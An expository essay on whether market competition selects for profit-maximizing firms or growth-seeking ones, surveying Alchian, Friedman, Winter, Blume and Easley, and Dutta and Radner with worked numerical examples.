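# Whether market selection favors growth-seeking firms over profit maximizers

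## What market selection means and what firms might pursue

Market selection is the process by which competition changes which kinds of firm exist and how much of the market each holds. A firm that covers its costs can stay in business and add capacity. One that keeps losing money eventually closes or sells up, and its customers go elsewhere. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have used this process to defend the standard assumption that firms maximize profit. They argue that even if managers do not try to maximize profit, or do not know how, competition removes the firms that fail to do so, and the survivors look like profit maximizers.

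Firms that pursue size are a harder test for this argument than wasteful firms. A wasteful firm gains nothing in return for its lower profit, while a firm that gives up profit to expand gains plants, staff and customers. It earns less on each dollar invested but may have more dollars invested. If selection works partly through size, it is far from clear whether growth-seeking firms or profit maximizers end up with the market.

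### Seeking growth and growing fast

A profit maximizer is a firm that maximizes the present value of its future payments to its owners. Present value counts later payments for less, because the owners could have invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. A firm's cost of capital is the return that investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Owners gain when the firm reinvests its profit in projects that return more than the cost of capital, but they would do better with the cash if the projects return less. A growth-seeking firm expands beyond the point at which further investment earns its cost of capital. Both kinds of firm can fund expansion from retained earnings, the profit that a firm keeps instead of paying it to its owners.

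Growth alone does not distinguish growth-seeking firms from profit maximizers. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each have $500 million of capital, a profit of $100 million this year and a cost of capital of 10 percent. Capital never wears out, and every project yields the same return each year forever. Alder can invest its whole $100 million at 20 percent. Birch has only $40 million worth of projects that good, and any further investment earns 5 percent. If both maximize profit, Alder invests everything and its capital grows by 20 percent in a year, while Birch invests $40 million, pays $60 million to its owners and grows its capital by 8 percent. If Birch's managers invest the full $100 million instead, Birch is a growth-seeking firm, but its capital grows exactly as fast as that of the profit-maximizing Alder.

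| Millions of dollars | Invests | Pays owners | Capital next year | Profit next year | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, maximizing profit | 100 | 0 | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Birch, maximizing profit | 40 | 60 | 540 | 108 | 20% |
| Birch, seeking growth | 100 | 0 | 600 | 111 | 18.5% |

The extra $60 million invested in Birch earns $3 million a year, while the owners could have earned $6 million elsewhere. At a 10 percent cost of capital, losing $3 million a year forever is equivalent to losing $30 million today, so Birch's extra size costs its owners $30 million. The loss is visible only in the return on the last dollars invested, which outsiders rarely see. Growth-seeking Birch grows at the same rate as Alder, its profit-maximizing twin, and its new projects return 11 percent on average, which is above the cost of capital. Birch also reports a higher total profit next year,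 $111 million against Alder's $108 million.

Managers might want such growth because their pay, prestige and job security often rise with the size of the firm, even where the threat of a takeover restrains them. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most operating and investment decisions, regardless of who owns it. The question of what firms pursue arises again for these firms because their objectives would come from training and instructions instead of a manager's career interests, and a developer could copy the same objective into many firms at once.

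### Alchian: positive profit is enough

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) gave the selection argument its modern form. Economists were then arguing over whether businessmen really think in terms of textbook cost curves, and both sides judged the theory by the answer. Alchian thought both positions irrelevant, as he later told a conference (quoted in Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*).

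Alchian began by doubting that anyone could follow the instruction "maximize profit." Under uncertainty, an action has a spread of possible outcomes, of which only one will happen. If one plan has a higher average profit and a wider spread than another, it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. In his view, choosing the higher average does not help, because it ignores the spread. The definition of a profit maximizer given above has the same problem when the future is uncertain. In their survey of the field, *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) report a common alternative, in which the firm maximizes the expected value of its discounted payments to owners. This definition is workable, but it does not answer Alchian's objection about the spread.

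So he turned from what firms intend to what happens to them. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits," he wrote, are the mark of viability. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to either result. The standard is also relative, as in a race, where the fastest runner wins even if all the competitors loaf.

To show how selection can produce order without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the travelers knew. If the gasoline moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveler changes course. In his similar business example, wages rise and every businessman tells a surveyor that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms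 that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls even though no firm has changed its own.

Alchian put equal stress on luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's great age is therefore no evidence of good policy unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took. Some large, old companies that pursue growth may simply have survived by luck.

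By Alchian's standard, the growth-seeking Birch is in no danger, because it makes $111 million. Rivals would have to push its prices down a long way before its 5 percent projects caused the whole firm to lose money, and they will not do that if they are making little effort themselves.

### Enke and Friedman: from positive to maximum

Stephen Enke, a colleague who had urged Alchian to write the article, thought competition would tighten the standard over time. In a 1951 passage that Blume and Easley quote, he argued that where firms compete actively, selection in the long run tends to leave only those that have managed, "almost or completely, to optimize their position". He exempted isolated monopolies. This can happen because firms with lower costs expand, which lowers the price until only firms at or near the best available policy can cover their costs. Positive profit is then nearly the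 same as maximum profit.

Enke's version is a greater threat to growth-seeking firms than Alchian's. Birch can afford its 5 percent projects because its other projects earn 20 percent. In Enke's long run, no firm has 20 percent projects. Every firm earns at best what he called normal profits, just enough to keep capital in the business, so a growth-seeking firm has no surplus to spend on size. But the firm need not fail. A 5 percent return is poor when investors could get 10 percent elsewhere, but it is still an accounting profit, and the firm can keep operating and expanding as long as its owners cannot withdraw their money.

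Milton Friedman used selection differently in 1953, to defend the assumption of profit maximization as a tool of prediction. He argued that, given natural selection, economists could accept the assumption largely because it summarizes the conditions for survival. A business that behaves consistently with maximization, he wrote, "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while one that does not will lose resources and can keep going only with money from outside. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote the passage and separate two claims within the general position. The first is that market forces weed out firms that do not maximize profit, and the second is that the market in the long run behaves as the textbook model of profit-maximizing firms predicts. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

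They also distinguish two ways the market can weed out firms that fail to maximize profits. These firms may run short of retained earnings, or investors may decline to fund them. Friedman assumes that the firm with the best returns also acquires the most resources and expands most, a step that Sidney Winter began to model formally in 1964. The assumption is safe when the rival is wasteful, but not in Birch's case, because the profit-maximizing version pays $60 million to its owners and the growth-seeking version keeps it. If firms expand only through retained earnings, the one that treats its owners worse may well expand faster. Investors' funding decisions work against that firm only if investors notice and can act.

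As Blume and Easley point out, selection can only favor kinds of firm that exist. This also limits both Enke's and Friedman's arguments, because selection cannot favor profit maximizers in a market that has none.

Some of Alchian's modern followers rely even more heavily on survival as evidence. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) suggest that the apparent defects of profitable firms may help them by restraining the biases of the people inside. These defects are conservatism, bureaucracy and agency costs, the losses that owners bear when managers pursue their own ends. Manne and Zywicki treat the persistence of these defects as strong evidence for this reading. It might be right in particular cases, but as a general rule it could not be proved wrong, because any taste for size that lasted would count as efficient just for lasting. Firms can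 also persist through luck, as Borel's coin-tossers do. A test therefore needs a measure of profit or cost that does not depend on which firms survived.

### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, who later wrote a well-known theory of how firms grow, attacked the biological analogy in 1952. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* recounts her argument that an analogy explains something only if two processes have enough in common for the explanation of one to carry over to the other. She thought organisms and firms differ too much for this because people run firms, and people have purposes. She saw the striving for profit as a chief cause of what firms do, so she rejected any theory that had no room for it. She also objected on political grounds that attributing the development of firms to laws of nature gives it an aura of "naturalness" and draws attention away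 from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she cited John D. Rockefeller's comparison of a large business to a prize rose that blooms because someone has sacrificed the buds around it.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". Readers of an earlier draft with no biology in it had urged him to add some to make the theory easier to understand. Levallois largely agrees with Alchian, and traces the logic of the argument to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives orderly behavior in bulk from the erratic motion of many particles.

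The reply is partly right, since a firm that runs out of cash cannot pay its suppliers, whether or not the biological analogy holds. But part of Penrose's objection still stands. The "types" in a selection argument are much less fixed than species, because a board that sees a rival prosper can quickly change its firm's objective. The mix of types can therefore shift through persuasion, fashion or a new chief executive before any firm goes bankrupt. Penrose did accept that firms tend to expand. She wrote in 1955 that a predisposition to grow is part of their very nature, and that it depends on human motives, usually the businessman's search for profits. She thus tied growth to the pursuit of profit, whereas a growth-seeking firm separates the two. She softened her view late in life, and in 1995 she praised the spread of evolutionary thinking in economics.

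### Longer life, faster growth, more imitators

Alchian's article contains three ways for a type of firm to win, which he did not strictly separate. Firms of that type may survive longer, they may "grow relative to other firms and become the prevailing type", or other firms may copy them. He treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. He thought it had spread conventional markups and standard accounting ratios, because managers who cannot calculate the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common.

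The winner can depend on whether selection is measured by growth, survival or copying. Suppose the two versions of Birch compete as separate firms and start out equal. After a year the growth-seeker has $600 million of capital and the profit maximizer has $540 million, so the growth-seeker is ahead on growth, with nearly 53 percent of their combined capital. Survival depends on what the additional $60 million bought. Buildings that the firm could sell in a bad year improve its chances, while a plant with heavy fixed running costs reduces them. Imitators will copy the growth-seeker if they compare total profit, but the profit maximizer if they compare return on capital. They also cannot easily tell which of a successful firm's habits made it successful, so those who copy a growth-seeker's excellent product may also copy its pursuit of size.

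Theorists often also ask whether a winning type can hold its position. A behavior or objective is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. Driving on the left is stable in Britain because a lone driver on the right is likely to crash, and driving on the right is stable in France for the same reason. Stability therefore does not show that a behavior is the best one available or explain how it became common. For firms, one test is whether growth-seeking spreads when a single growth-seeking firm enters a market full of profit maximizers. The other is whether profit maximizing spreads when a single profit maximizer enters a market full of growth-seekers. If neither spreads, the outcome depends on which type was there first. If both spread, the market may settle into a mixture.

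*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) gives a reason why profit maximizers might not be the most likely to survive. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if doing so harms its profit-maximizing competitors more than itself, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Alchian's race allows for this, since a runner who can slow the others does not have to be fast. The tactic depends on having few rivals. If one wheat farmer among thousands overproduces, he bears the loss himself and barely changes the price the others receive.

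## Firms that grow only from their own profits

Friedman's argument is most likely to hold where firms cannot borrow or sell shares and so can add capacity only out of retained earnings. A firm that earns less then has less money to expand. Sidney Winter modeled this setting and also found gaps in Friedman's account of it.

### What selection acts on

Friedman allowed that a firm's behavior could come from habit or even chance, so long as the firms that happened to behave profitably grew. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that this argument fails if the behavior is due to chance. Suppose a firm chooses its output by rolling dice and hits on the most profitable figure. It earns well and expands. The next year it rolls again, and although it is bigger, it is just as likely as before to choose the wrong output. The lucky firm now has more capital,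 but its growth has not made any way of behaving more common.

Selection therefore needs decision rules, which are standing ways of turning prices and other news into decisions, that a firm still follows after it has grown. For example, Birch might reinvest all its profit every year, whatever its projects return, and competition can then raise or lower the market share of firms that follow this rule. Competition has almost nothing to select if a new manager at Birch overexpands for one year and the board then stops it.

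Selection also requires something to keep a firm's rule in place, as genes do in biology. *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) attributes this persistence to satisficing, which means stopping at a result that is good enough. Managers who are making an acceptable profit keep their rules, while those who are losing money look for new ones. The "innovating remnant" consists of firms that keep experimenting even when their profits are acceptable. Without them, an industry could settle on rules that are merely adequate.

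A rule's survival shows only that it worked under the conditions that firms actually met. Managers who set the right output during twenty years of stable wages may still respond badly when wages double. This is a problem for Friedman, who wanted the assumption of profit maximization mainly to predict how firms respond to change.

### The most profitable rule takes over

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) described firms by their capabilities and decision rules, had them search for better ones, and used computer simulations to study how industries of such firms develop. Their argument for profit maximization uses a much simpler case in which, according to Blume and Easley's survey, prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and investment depends on retained earnings.

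Each firm starts with some capital and a rule for using it. Because the price never moves and everyone has the same technology, a given rule earns the same return on capital every year, however large the firm becomes and whoever its rivals are. If the firm puts all its profit into new capacity, a 10 percent return enlarges it by 10 percent. Its share of the industry's capital then follows from simple arithmetic:

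new share = old share × (1 + the firm's return) ÷ (1 + the industry's average return)

This is a case of replicator dynamics, in which a firm's market share rises in proportion to the gap between its fitness and the market average. Fitness is the rate at which a type of firm expands, and here it depends only on the firm's return. As firms with higher returns gain share, the average rises. A firm with a middling return may gain share at first, but it loses share once the average passes it. The average can never pass the firm with the highest return, so that firm's share keeps rising until it holds almost the whole market.

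The other firms can make money and grow while losing share. A firm that earns 8 percent in an industry whose leader earns 10 percent grows every year, but its share of the industry goes to zero.

### A 120-year race

Suppose those two firms are the whole industry, both reinvest all their profits, and the better firm starts with 10 percent of the capital. The average return is then 8.2 percent, and after one year the better firm's share is 10.17 percent. Its capital grows by about 1.85 percent a year relative to its rival's (1.10/1.08). The rival starts with nine times as much capital, so catching up takes about 120 years. Going from half of the capital to 90 percent takes about another 120.

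| Returns of the two firms | Better firm's starting share | Years until it holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 10% | 47 |
| 10% and 8% | 10% | 120 |
| 10% and 9% | 10% | 241 |
| 10% and 8% | 1% | 250 |

A gap of two percentage points is sizable, and a firm would have to maintain it for longer than most firms survive. Winter's requirement that rules last is therefore much harder to meet, because the better firm has to follow the same rule through several generations of managers. If profitable behavior spreads through an industry in ten or twenty years, imitation, entry or bankruptcy must account for most of the spread.

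The example also can't show whether selection favors growth-seeking, because it doesn't specify the cost of capital. If the cost of capital is 9 percent, the firm earning 10 percent is right to reinvest and the firm earning 8 percent is growth-seeking. At 7 percent, both are right to reinvest. At 12 percent, both are growth-seeking, and a profit maximizer would pay out its profit and not grow at all. In every case, the firm earning 10 percent wins the race in 120 years. A firm's growth rate is its return on capital multiplied by its reinvestment rate, the share of profit that it puts into new capacity. When reinvestment rates are equal, the firm with the highest return also grows fastest, so its success could be credited to either objective. The two objectives can be told apart only when reinvestment rates differ.

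### When the price can fall

Over 120 years, the two firms' combined capital grows more than 18,000-fold. No market could absorb that much output at an unchanged price, so the fixed-price assumption fails long before selection has finished.

A falling price alone does not help the better firm catch up much faster. If the price drops until the better firm just breaks even and its rival loses 2 percent of its capital a year, the better firm still needs about 109 years to catch up. But the rival may have to close before then because it is losing money.

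Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, built a model in which firms never grow or try to maximize profit, and selection works only through closure. One firm enters the industry each period with a product slightly different from the others. It draws its output at random on entry and can never change it. Each entrant takes some demand away from the firms already there, and a firm leaves once its accumulated profits turn negative. Luo proved that if firms are small relative to the market and entry is cheap enough, the firms left after a long time almost certainly have the best technology and the strongest demand, and produce close to the output that maximizes their profit.

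Being larger does not protect a firm in this model. A firm that produced more than the survivors would have a lower average cost, but it would fail because it would have to cut its price by more than its average cost fell. The result depends on an endless supply of newcomers, some of whom happen to make all the right choices. It also concerns firms that produce too much from the start, whereas a growth-seeking firm that has built up profits in good years could use them to cover losses for some time.

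### Blume and Easley's theorem

Blume and Easley's 2002 article goes further by letting all prices respond to what firms do. Workers supply the inputs. Each firm belongs to one capitalist, who takes its revenue each period, consumes part of it and reinvests the rest in the firm. The firm must use that money to pay for its inputs in advance, and sells the output one period later. Nobody can borrow money or invest in another firm.

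The profit maximizers in this model earn as much revenue as they can from the money their owners invest. Blume and Easley proved that such a firm eliminates a rival if their owners are equally patient, the rival never earns more from a given sum, and it keeps earning less by at least some fixed proportion. If one owner is more patient than the other, the less profitable firm can win. In their proof, the owner with better investment opportunities has more reason to postpone consumption, so over time his consumption rises without limit relative to the other owner's. Because the economy can produce only so much, the other owner's consumption must fall towards zero, and so must his firm's capital.

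Sole producers are an exception. If only one firm makes a good, the good's price rises steeply as the firm shrinks, so the firm becomes profitable again however badly its managers run it. Enke had exempted isolated monopolies for much the same reason.

Friedman's first claim, that competition weeds out firms that do not maximize profit, thus holds under fairly general conditions. But the theorem shows only that competition eliminates firms that get too little out of their budgets. In the model, the owner decides how much to reinvest, so no manager can keep money that the owner wants, and the growth-seeking version of Birch cannot arise.

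### Bread and butter

Friedman's second claim was that the market in the long run behaves as the textbook model predicts. Blume and Easley found that this is true if the market reaches a steady state, where firms' shares of capital no longer change. In a steady state, only profit maximizers have any capital, and if every technology is in use, the outcome is the textbook one. However, the market may never reach a steady state.

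They show this with an economy of two firms, both of which maximize profit. Their model has two abstract goods, which this section calls bread and butter. From one unit of input, the baker makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, while the dairy makes 1 unit of butter and 0.001 of bread. One unit of input is available each period, and each firm buys a share of it equal to its share of capital. Owners always reinvest the same fraction of their revenue.

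Everything then depends on how willingly consumers replace one good with the other, which Blume and Easley describe with a parameter r. When r is close to 1, butter will do almost as well as bread. As r becomes more negative, people increasingly want the two together. With r at −2, a baker who holds a share R of the capital this period has the share R′ in the next:

R′ = R × (1/x³ + 0.1/y³) ÷ (1/x² + 1/y²)

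Here x is the output of bread, 0.001 + 0.999R, and y is the output of butter, 1 − 0.9R. The steady state is at 53.6 percent. If the baker starts at 50 percent, close to the steady state, the equation gives the following path:

| Period | Baker's share of capital | Bread | Butter | Price of bread (butter = 1) | Change in baker's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.33 | +18% |
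| 2 | 59% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.51 | −21% |
| 3 | 47% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.91 | +37% |
| 4 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.30 | −35% |
| Later, in alternation | 79% | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.05 | −55% |
| | 36% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 6.7 | +120% |

Bread is slightly scarce in the first period, so it sells well and the baker expands. The baker expands too much, so bread becomes cheap and the baker loses money, while the dairy earns well and then expands too much itself. The swings grow until the baker's share settles into alternating between about 79 and 36 percent. Both firms do the best they can with the money they have, yet consumers never get the mix of bread and butter they would prefer.

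When r is above −1.49, the swings die out and the economy settles at the textbook outcome. As r falls from −1.49 to −2.22, the economy repeats itself every two periods, and then every four. At lower values the path becomes chaotic, and the baker's share of the capital varies irregularly between about 20 percent and almost 100 percent.

### How inefficient firms can win

In a second example, Blume and Easley add two inefficient firms and let the dairy make slightly more bread, 0.05 units. A second-rate baker makes 0.9 units of bread and 0.15 of butter from a unit of input. A mixed farm makes 0.3 of bread and 0.7 of butter. Together, the original baker and dairy can outdo either new firm with the same input. For instance, if they split a unit of input 26 to 74, they make the same 0.3 units of bread as the farm but 0.76 of butter.

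If r is above −1.71, the two inefficient firms, the second-rate baker and the mixed farm, disappear, as Friedman would expect. They can survive once the economy starts to fluctuate. The farm survives when r is below −1.778, and the efficient dairy disappears at −5.243. Below about −7.64, only the two inefficient firms remain.

The cycle in the table helps explain how this can happen. Over two periods, the baker loses 55 percent and then gains 120 percent, while the dairy's capital roughly triples and then falls by about two-thirds, so both end about where they started. If a very small mixed farm enters, its capital grows by a factor of about 2.2 when butter is scarce and shrinks by only 12 percent when bread is scarce, because it always has some of the scarce good to sell. Over the two periods it grows by about 90 percent, while the efficient specialists do not grow. The long-run growth of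 a firm that relies on retained earnings depends on the product of its returns over time, so one very bad period can undo a very good one.

This does not contradict the theorem, because no single firm outperforms the farm at all prices. Only the baker and the dairy together could, and nothing in the market coordinates them. If they merged, the new firm could divide its capital properly between bread and butter, and the inefficient firms would disappear. Without such coordination, a better new technology can also fail. Blume and Easley simulated an economy with only the two inefficient firms and strongly complementary goods. An entrepreneur who entered with the baker's better technology lost his money, even when he started with a third of all the capital.

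The examples refute the claim that competition must favor efficient firms, but they do not establish that it often fails to do so in real industries. The swings are so large partly because firms in the model turn all their capital into inputs and back into cash every period, whereas a real bakery cannot lose half its ovens in a year. Owners in the model also foresee each glut but reinvest the usual fraction anyway, because they have nothing else to invest in. With a working capital market, investors who forecast correctly would take their money out of the bakery before the price of bread fell.

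### Koopmans's objection

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had anticipated much of this in 1957. He argued that if economists believe in profit maximization because firms that do anything else lose out to competitors, they should "postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" that follows from it in certain circumstances. That means modeling the competition and deriving firms' behavior from it. Nelson and Winter also recognized a difficulty: the ranking of rules by profitability may change with market conditions. A highly automated plant, for example, may earn more than its rivals in a boom and less in a slump. The best rule then depends on the mix of booms and slumps, which can itself depend on which rules are common.

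Blume and Easley agree with Koopmans, whose advice matters even more when profits are random. Their National Science Foundation proposal, archived on Grantome, reports preliminary signs that selection does not favor firms that maximize expected profit, even when their owners want them to. They conjecture that it favors firms that maximize the expected growth rate of their retained earnings, and say this fits "popular commentary about the objectives of large corporations".

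Suppose two firms reinvest all their profits. One earns 8 percent a year with certainty. The other has an even chance each year of gaining 60 percent or losing 40 percent, for an expected return of 10 percent. After one good year and one bad one, the risky firm has 96 percent of its starting capital, while the safe firm has almost 117 percent. In the long run, the safe firm will almost certainly be far larger, although its expected profit is lower every year.

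The safe firm is not necessarily growth-seeking. If its cost of capital is below 8 percent, it is right to reinvest and has only chosen the steadier of two plans. But managers who maximized the growth of retained earnings, and who also controlled dividends, would never pay any. They would keep reinvesting after the return fell below the cost of capital, and their firm would then be growth-seeking.

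## Firms that can go bankrupt

In the models of competition through retained earnings, a firm that does badly shrinks but never loses everything, so it can always recover. Real firms have wages and rent to pay, and a run of losses can use up all their cash. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, included this risk and reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, profit maximizers are certain to fail, while some firms that give up profit may survive forever.

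### A reserve against losses

Each firm starts with some capital. Its earnings arrive continuously and at random, and they can be negative. Earnings add to the firm's capital, payouts reduce it, and the firm fails as soon as its capital reaches zero. The manager decides when to pay money out, and may also choose between activities that all carry some risk but differ in how much they earn on average and how risky they are.

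Dutta and Radner also assume decreasing returns to scale. An extra dollar of capital must add less to the firm's average yearly earnings than a year's interest on that dollar. In the simplest version it adds nothing, and the capital is only a cash reserve. The model therefore describes a firm that has run out of good investments, like Birch after its first $40 million. With constant or increasing returns, the firm's maximum profit would be infinite or zero. *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale* (Radner 1996) gives conditions under which a profit-maximizing firm that can change its scale is still certain to go bankrupt eventually.

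Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of payouts. They considered the present value of earnings instead, but a manager who maximized that would never pay anything out, because payouts add nothing to earnings and bring bankruptcy closer. Investors would put money into the firm and get nothing back.

### Why the profit maximizer fails

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and has a cost of capital of 10 percent. Its cash reserve earns no interest. When the manager keeps a dollar in reserve instead of paying it out, the owners have to wait for their money, but the firm is less likely to fail and lose all its future earnings.

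This protection is worth a lot when the reserve is small. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, an extra dollar in the firm is worth $2.62 to the owners when the reserve is $1 million, $1.32 when it is $3 million and $1.02 when it is $5 million. At $5.74 million it is worth $1, and above that level the owners would rather have the cash. Dutta and Radner call this level b* and prove that the most profitable policy is to pay out nothing while the reserve is below it and to pay out any excess immediately.

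A profit maximizer's reserve therefore never exceeds $5.74 million. Each time it reaches that level, a run of losses may wipe it out before it can recover. The chance of this does not shrink as the firm ages, and the firm faces it repeatedly, so it eventually fails. In this example it lasts 27.5 years on average. If the cost of capital is 5 percent, the owners lose less by waiting, so b* rises to $8.38 million and the average life to 121 years, but failure is still certain.

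The manager has made no mistake, because holding more cash could postpone failure but would cost the owners more than the delay was worth to them.

### Firms that may last forever

Now suppose that the manager pays out a fixed amount each year, less than the firm earns on average, and keeps the rest. For a firm with average yearly earnings m, yearly payout w, starting capital y and variance of earnings s² (the square of the standard deviation), the probability of never failing is:

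chance of surviving forever = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s²)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With earnings of 1, a payout of 0.5, a variance of 4 and capital of 10, all in millions of dollars, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 × 10 ÷ 4, or −2.5. Since exp(−2.5) is about 0.08, the firm has a 92 percent chance of surviving forever.

It can do so because its reserve can grow without limit. The reserve grows by half a million dollars a year on average, so most of the danger comes early. If the reserve reaches $30 million, the chance that the firm will ever fail is about one in 1,800. The formula applies only if the payout is below average earnings. If the payout equals or exceeds average earnings, the firm is certain to fail.

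| Policy, starting with $10 million | Chance of surviving forever | Present value of payouts at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | 99.3% | 0 |
| Pay $0.5 million a year | 91.8% | $4.9 million |
| Pay $0.8 million a year | 63.2% | $7.5 million |
| Pay $1 million a year | 0 | $8.9 million |
| Pay out everything above $5.74 million | 0 | $14.3 million |

However, at a 10 percent cost of capital, investors would not fund the firm with a 92 percent chance of surviving, because they would put in $10 million and get payouts worth only $4.9 million. At 4 percent, the same payouts would be worth $12 million, so they would fund it. Dutta and Radner therefore had to show that a firm can offer investors a competitive return and still have a chance of lasting forever.

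### Why investors fund them

Investors in the model put their money wherever the expected return is highest. Supply and demand for funds set a market return that every funded firm has to offer. Some firms are productive enough to pay more. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur would keep the difference, but another entrepreneur can leave it in the firm.

Suppose the example firm needs a reserve of $5.74 million and another $3 million for unrecoverable start-up costs. Investors put up all $8.74 million. If the entrepreneur maximizes profit, total payouts are worth $10 million. He can promise investors 90 percent of the payouts, worth $9 million, which is enough to satisfy them if the market offers no better return on $8.74 million. He adds the remaining 10 percent of each payout to the reserve instead of taking it as income.

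Losses would eventually have emptied the reserve of a profit-maximizing firm with the same luck. At that point, this firm still has the money that the entrepreneur did not take, about $3.3 million on average. If it pays out $0.5 million a year from then on, its overall chance of surviving forever is about 45 percent. The investors get no less than the market offered them, because the entrepreneur has paid for the firm's survival out of his own income.

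This works only if some firms can beat the market return. If enough equally productive firms exist to absorb all the investors' money, competition between them pushes the return up until only profit maximizers can pay it. Dutta and Radner think this unlikely, because firms usually differ in productivity. Even if rivals can copy the best technology after a delay, its first users have an advantage until then, and some can use it to improve their chances of survival. The argument that markets select for profit maximizers holds in full only if rivals can copy the best firm instantly and without limit.

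Investors must also leave the growing reserve alone. Dutta and Radner concede that the threat of a takeover may restrain managers who accumulate too much, unless takeovers are very costly.

A model with bankruptcy has to explain why investors don't rescue a productive firm that was just unlucky. Dutta and Radner argue that legal fees and worse financial terms can make a rescue cost more than it is worth. If rescues are cheap, a profit maximizer can survive by raising new money after every crisis. It disappears only if rescues eventually become too expensive, for example because each one costs more than the last.

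### How long selection takes

New firms keep entering real markets, so profit maximizers would not disappear even if every one of them eventually failed. Dutta and Radner model this with an identical group of new firms seeking money each period. The number of profit maximizers then levels off as the number failing each period approaches the number entering. If each group also includes firms that will never fail, the number of those firms keeps rising, and profit maximizers eventually make up a negligible fraction of all firms.

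Firms that never fail can take centuries to outnumber profit maximizers. Suppose ten profit maximizers like the one in the example enter each year, along with an average of one firm that will never fail. Since profit maximizers last 27.5 years on average, their number levels off at about 275, and the firms that never fail need about 275 years to match it. At a 5 percent cost of capital, they need about 1,200 years. Technology and demand would change many times over such periods, so the assumption that a firm's prospects stay the same matters more than the certainty of eventual failure.

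### Hoarding and expansion

Under the definition used so far, a firm that keeps more than b* is growth-seeking, because its last dollars would be worth more to its owners outside the firm. But it grows by saving money that it can use to cover losses. A firm that spends the same money on risky projects does not get the same protection.

In Dutta and Radner's model, managers can choose between activities. Those who care only about survival pay out nothing and choose the activity with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. A profit maximizer chooses the same activity when his capital is close to zero, but near b* he chooses the one with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk. Suppose that the example firm, still with $10 million and paying out $0.5 million a year, switches to an activity that earns $1.5 million a year on average with a variance of 12. Its capital would then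 grow by an average of $1 million a year instead of $0.5 million, but its chance of failing would rise from 8 to 19 percent.

Capital in this model is always available to cover losses, whereas a firm that buys a factory may be unable to sell it in a crisis. Gordon and Rosenthal (2000), in *Capitalism's Growth Imperative*, kept productive capital and money separate. They simulated 10,000 identical firms with random profits. A firm went bankrupt when its net debt reached half the value of its productive capital. The firms at first followed a no-growth policy, replacing worn-out capital and spending, on average, what they earned. When the standard deviation of yearly profit was 40 percent of capital, more than half of the firms were bankrupt by the tenth period.

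Gordon and Rosenthal then tried two changes separately. When firms spent less than their average profit and only replaced worn-out capital, considerably more of them survived, especially where profits were fairly steady, but they hardly grew. When firms invested more but still spent all their average profit, the survivors grew much faster, but no more firms survived. When the standard deviation was 20 percent, firms that both saved and invested grew well, and almost none went bankrupt in 100 periods. At 60 percent, they went bankrupt almost as often as firms with no growth, but their capital and money grew much faster on average, even counting the failed firms. In the published version, Gordon and Rosenthal (2003) conclude that a plausible growth policy may bring growth but does not solve the problem of bankruptcy.

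The estimated bankruptcy rates are probably too high for most firms. The estimates are based on share returns because there was almost no direct data on how much profit rates vary, and share returns also move whenever investors change their minds about profits many years ahead. The contrast between saving and investing is more useful than the rates. It suggests that the possibility of bankruptcy gives an advantage to growth-seeking firms that accumulate cash, but not to those that spend all they have on expansion.

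Saving may also work less well as more firms do it. One firm's spending is another's revenue, and Gordon and Rosenthal point out that firms in a closed economy cannot all spend less than they earn unless someone else, such as the government, borrows the difference. This limit does not arise in Dutta and Radner's model, where no firm's behavior affects another's earnings. Their preliminary work on competition for customers suggested that such competition guarantees neither that profit maximizers outlast other firms nor that they fail.

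### Counting wealth instead of firms

Dutta and Radner's result is about the number of firms, but a few rich firms can matter more than many poor ones. Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the art of profit maximization*, measured both numbers and wealth. Dutta co-wrote both papers, and a draft of the second was circulating by 1992, so it is more a companion to the bankruptcy result than a reply to it.

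In Dutta and Sundaram's model, agents from two populations meet repeatedly at random. Whether an agent goes bankrupt in an encounter depends on both agents' strategies and wealth. Members of one population maximize their expected profit from each encounter, while members of the other maximize their chance of surviving it. The populations are otherwise identical. Dutta and Sundaram find that neither population dies out. The survival-seekers always make up more than half of the agents and can come to make up nearly all of them, but the profit maximizers hold at least half of the wealth and can come to hold nearly all of it.

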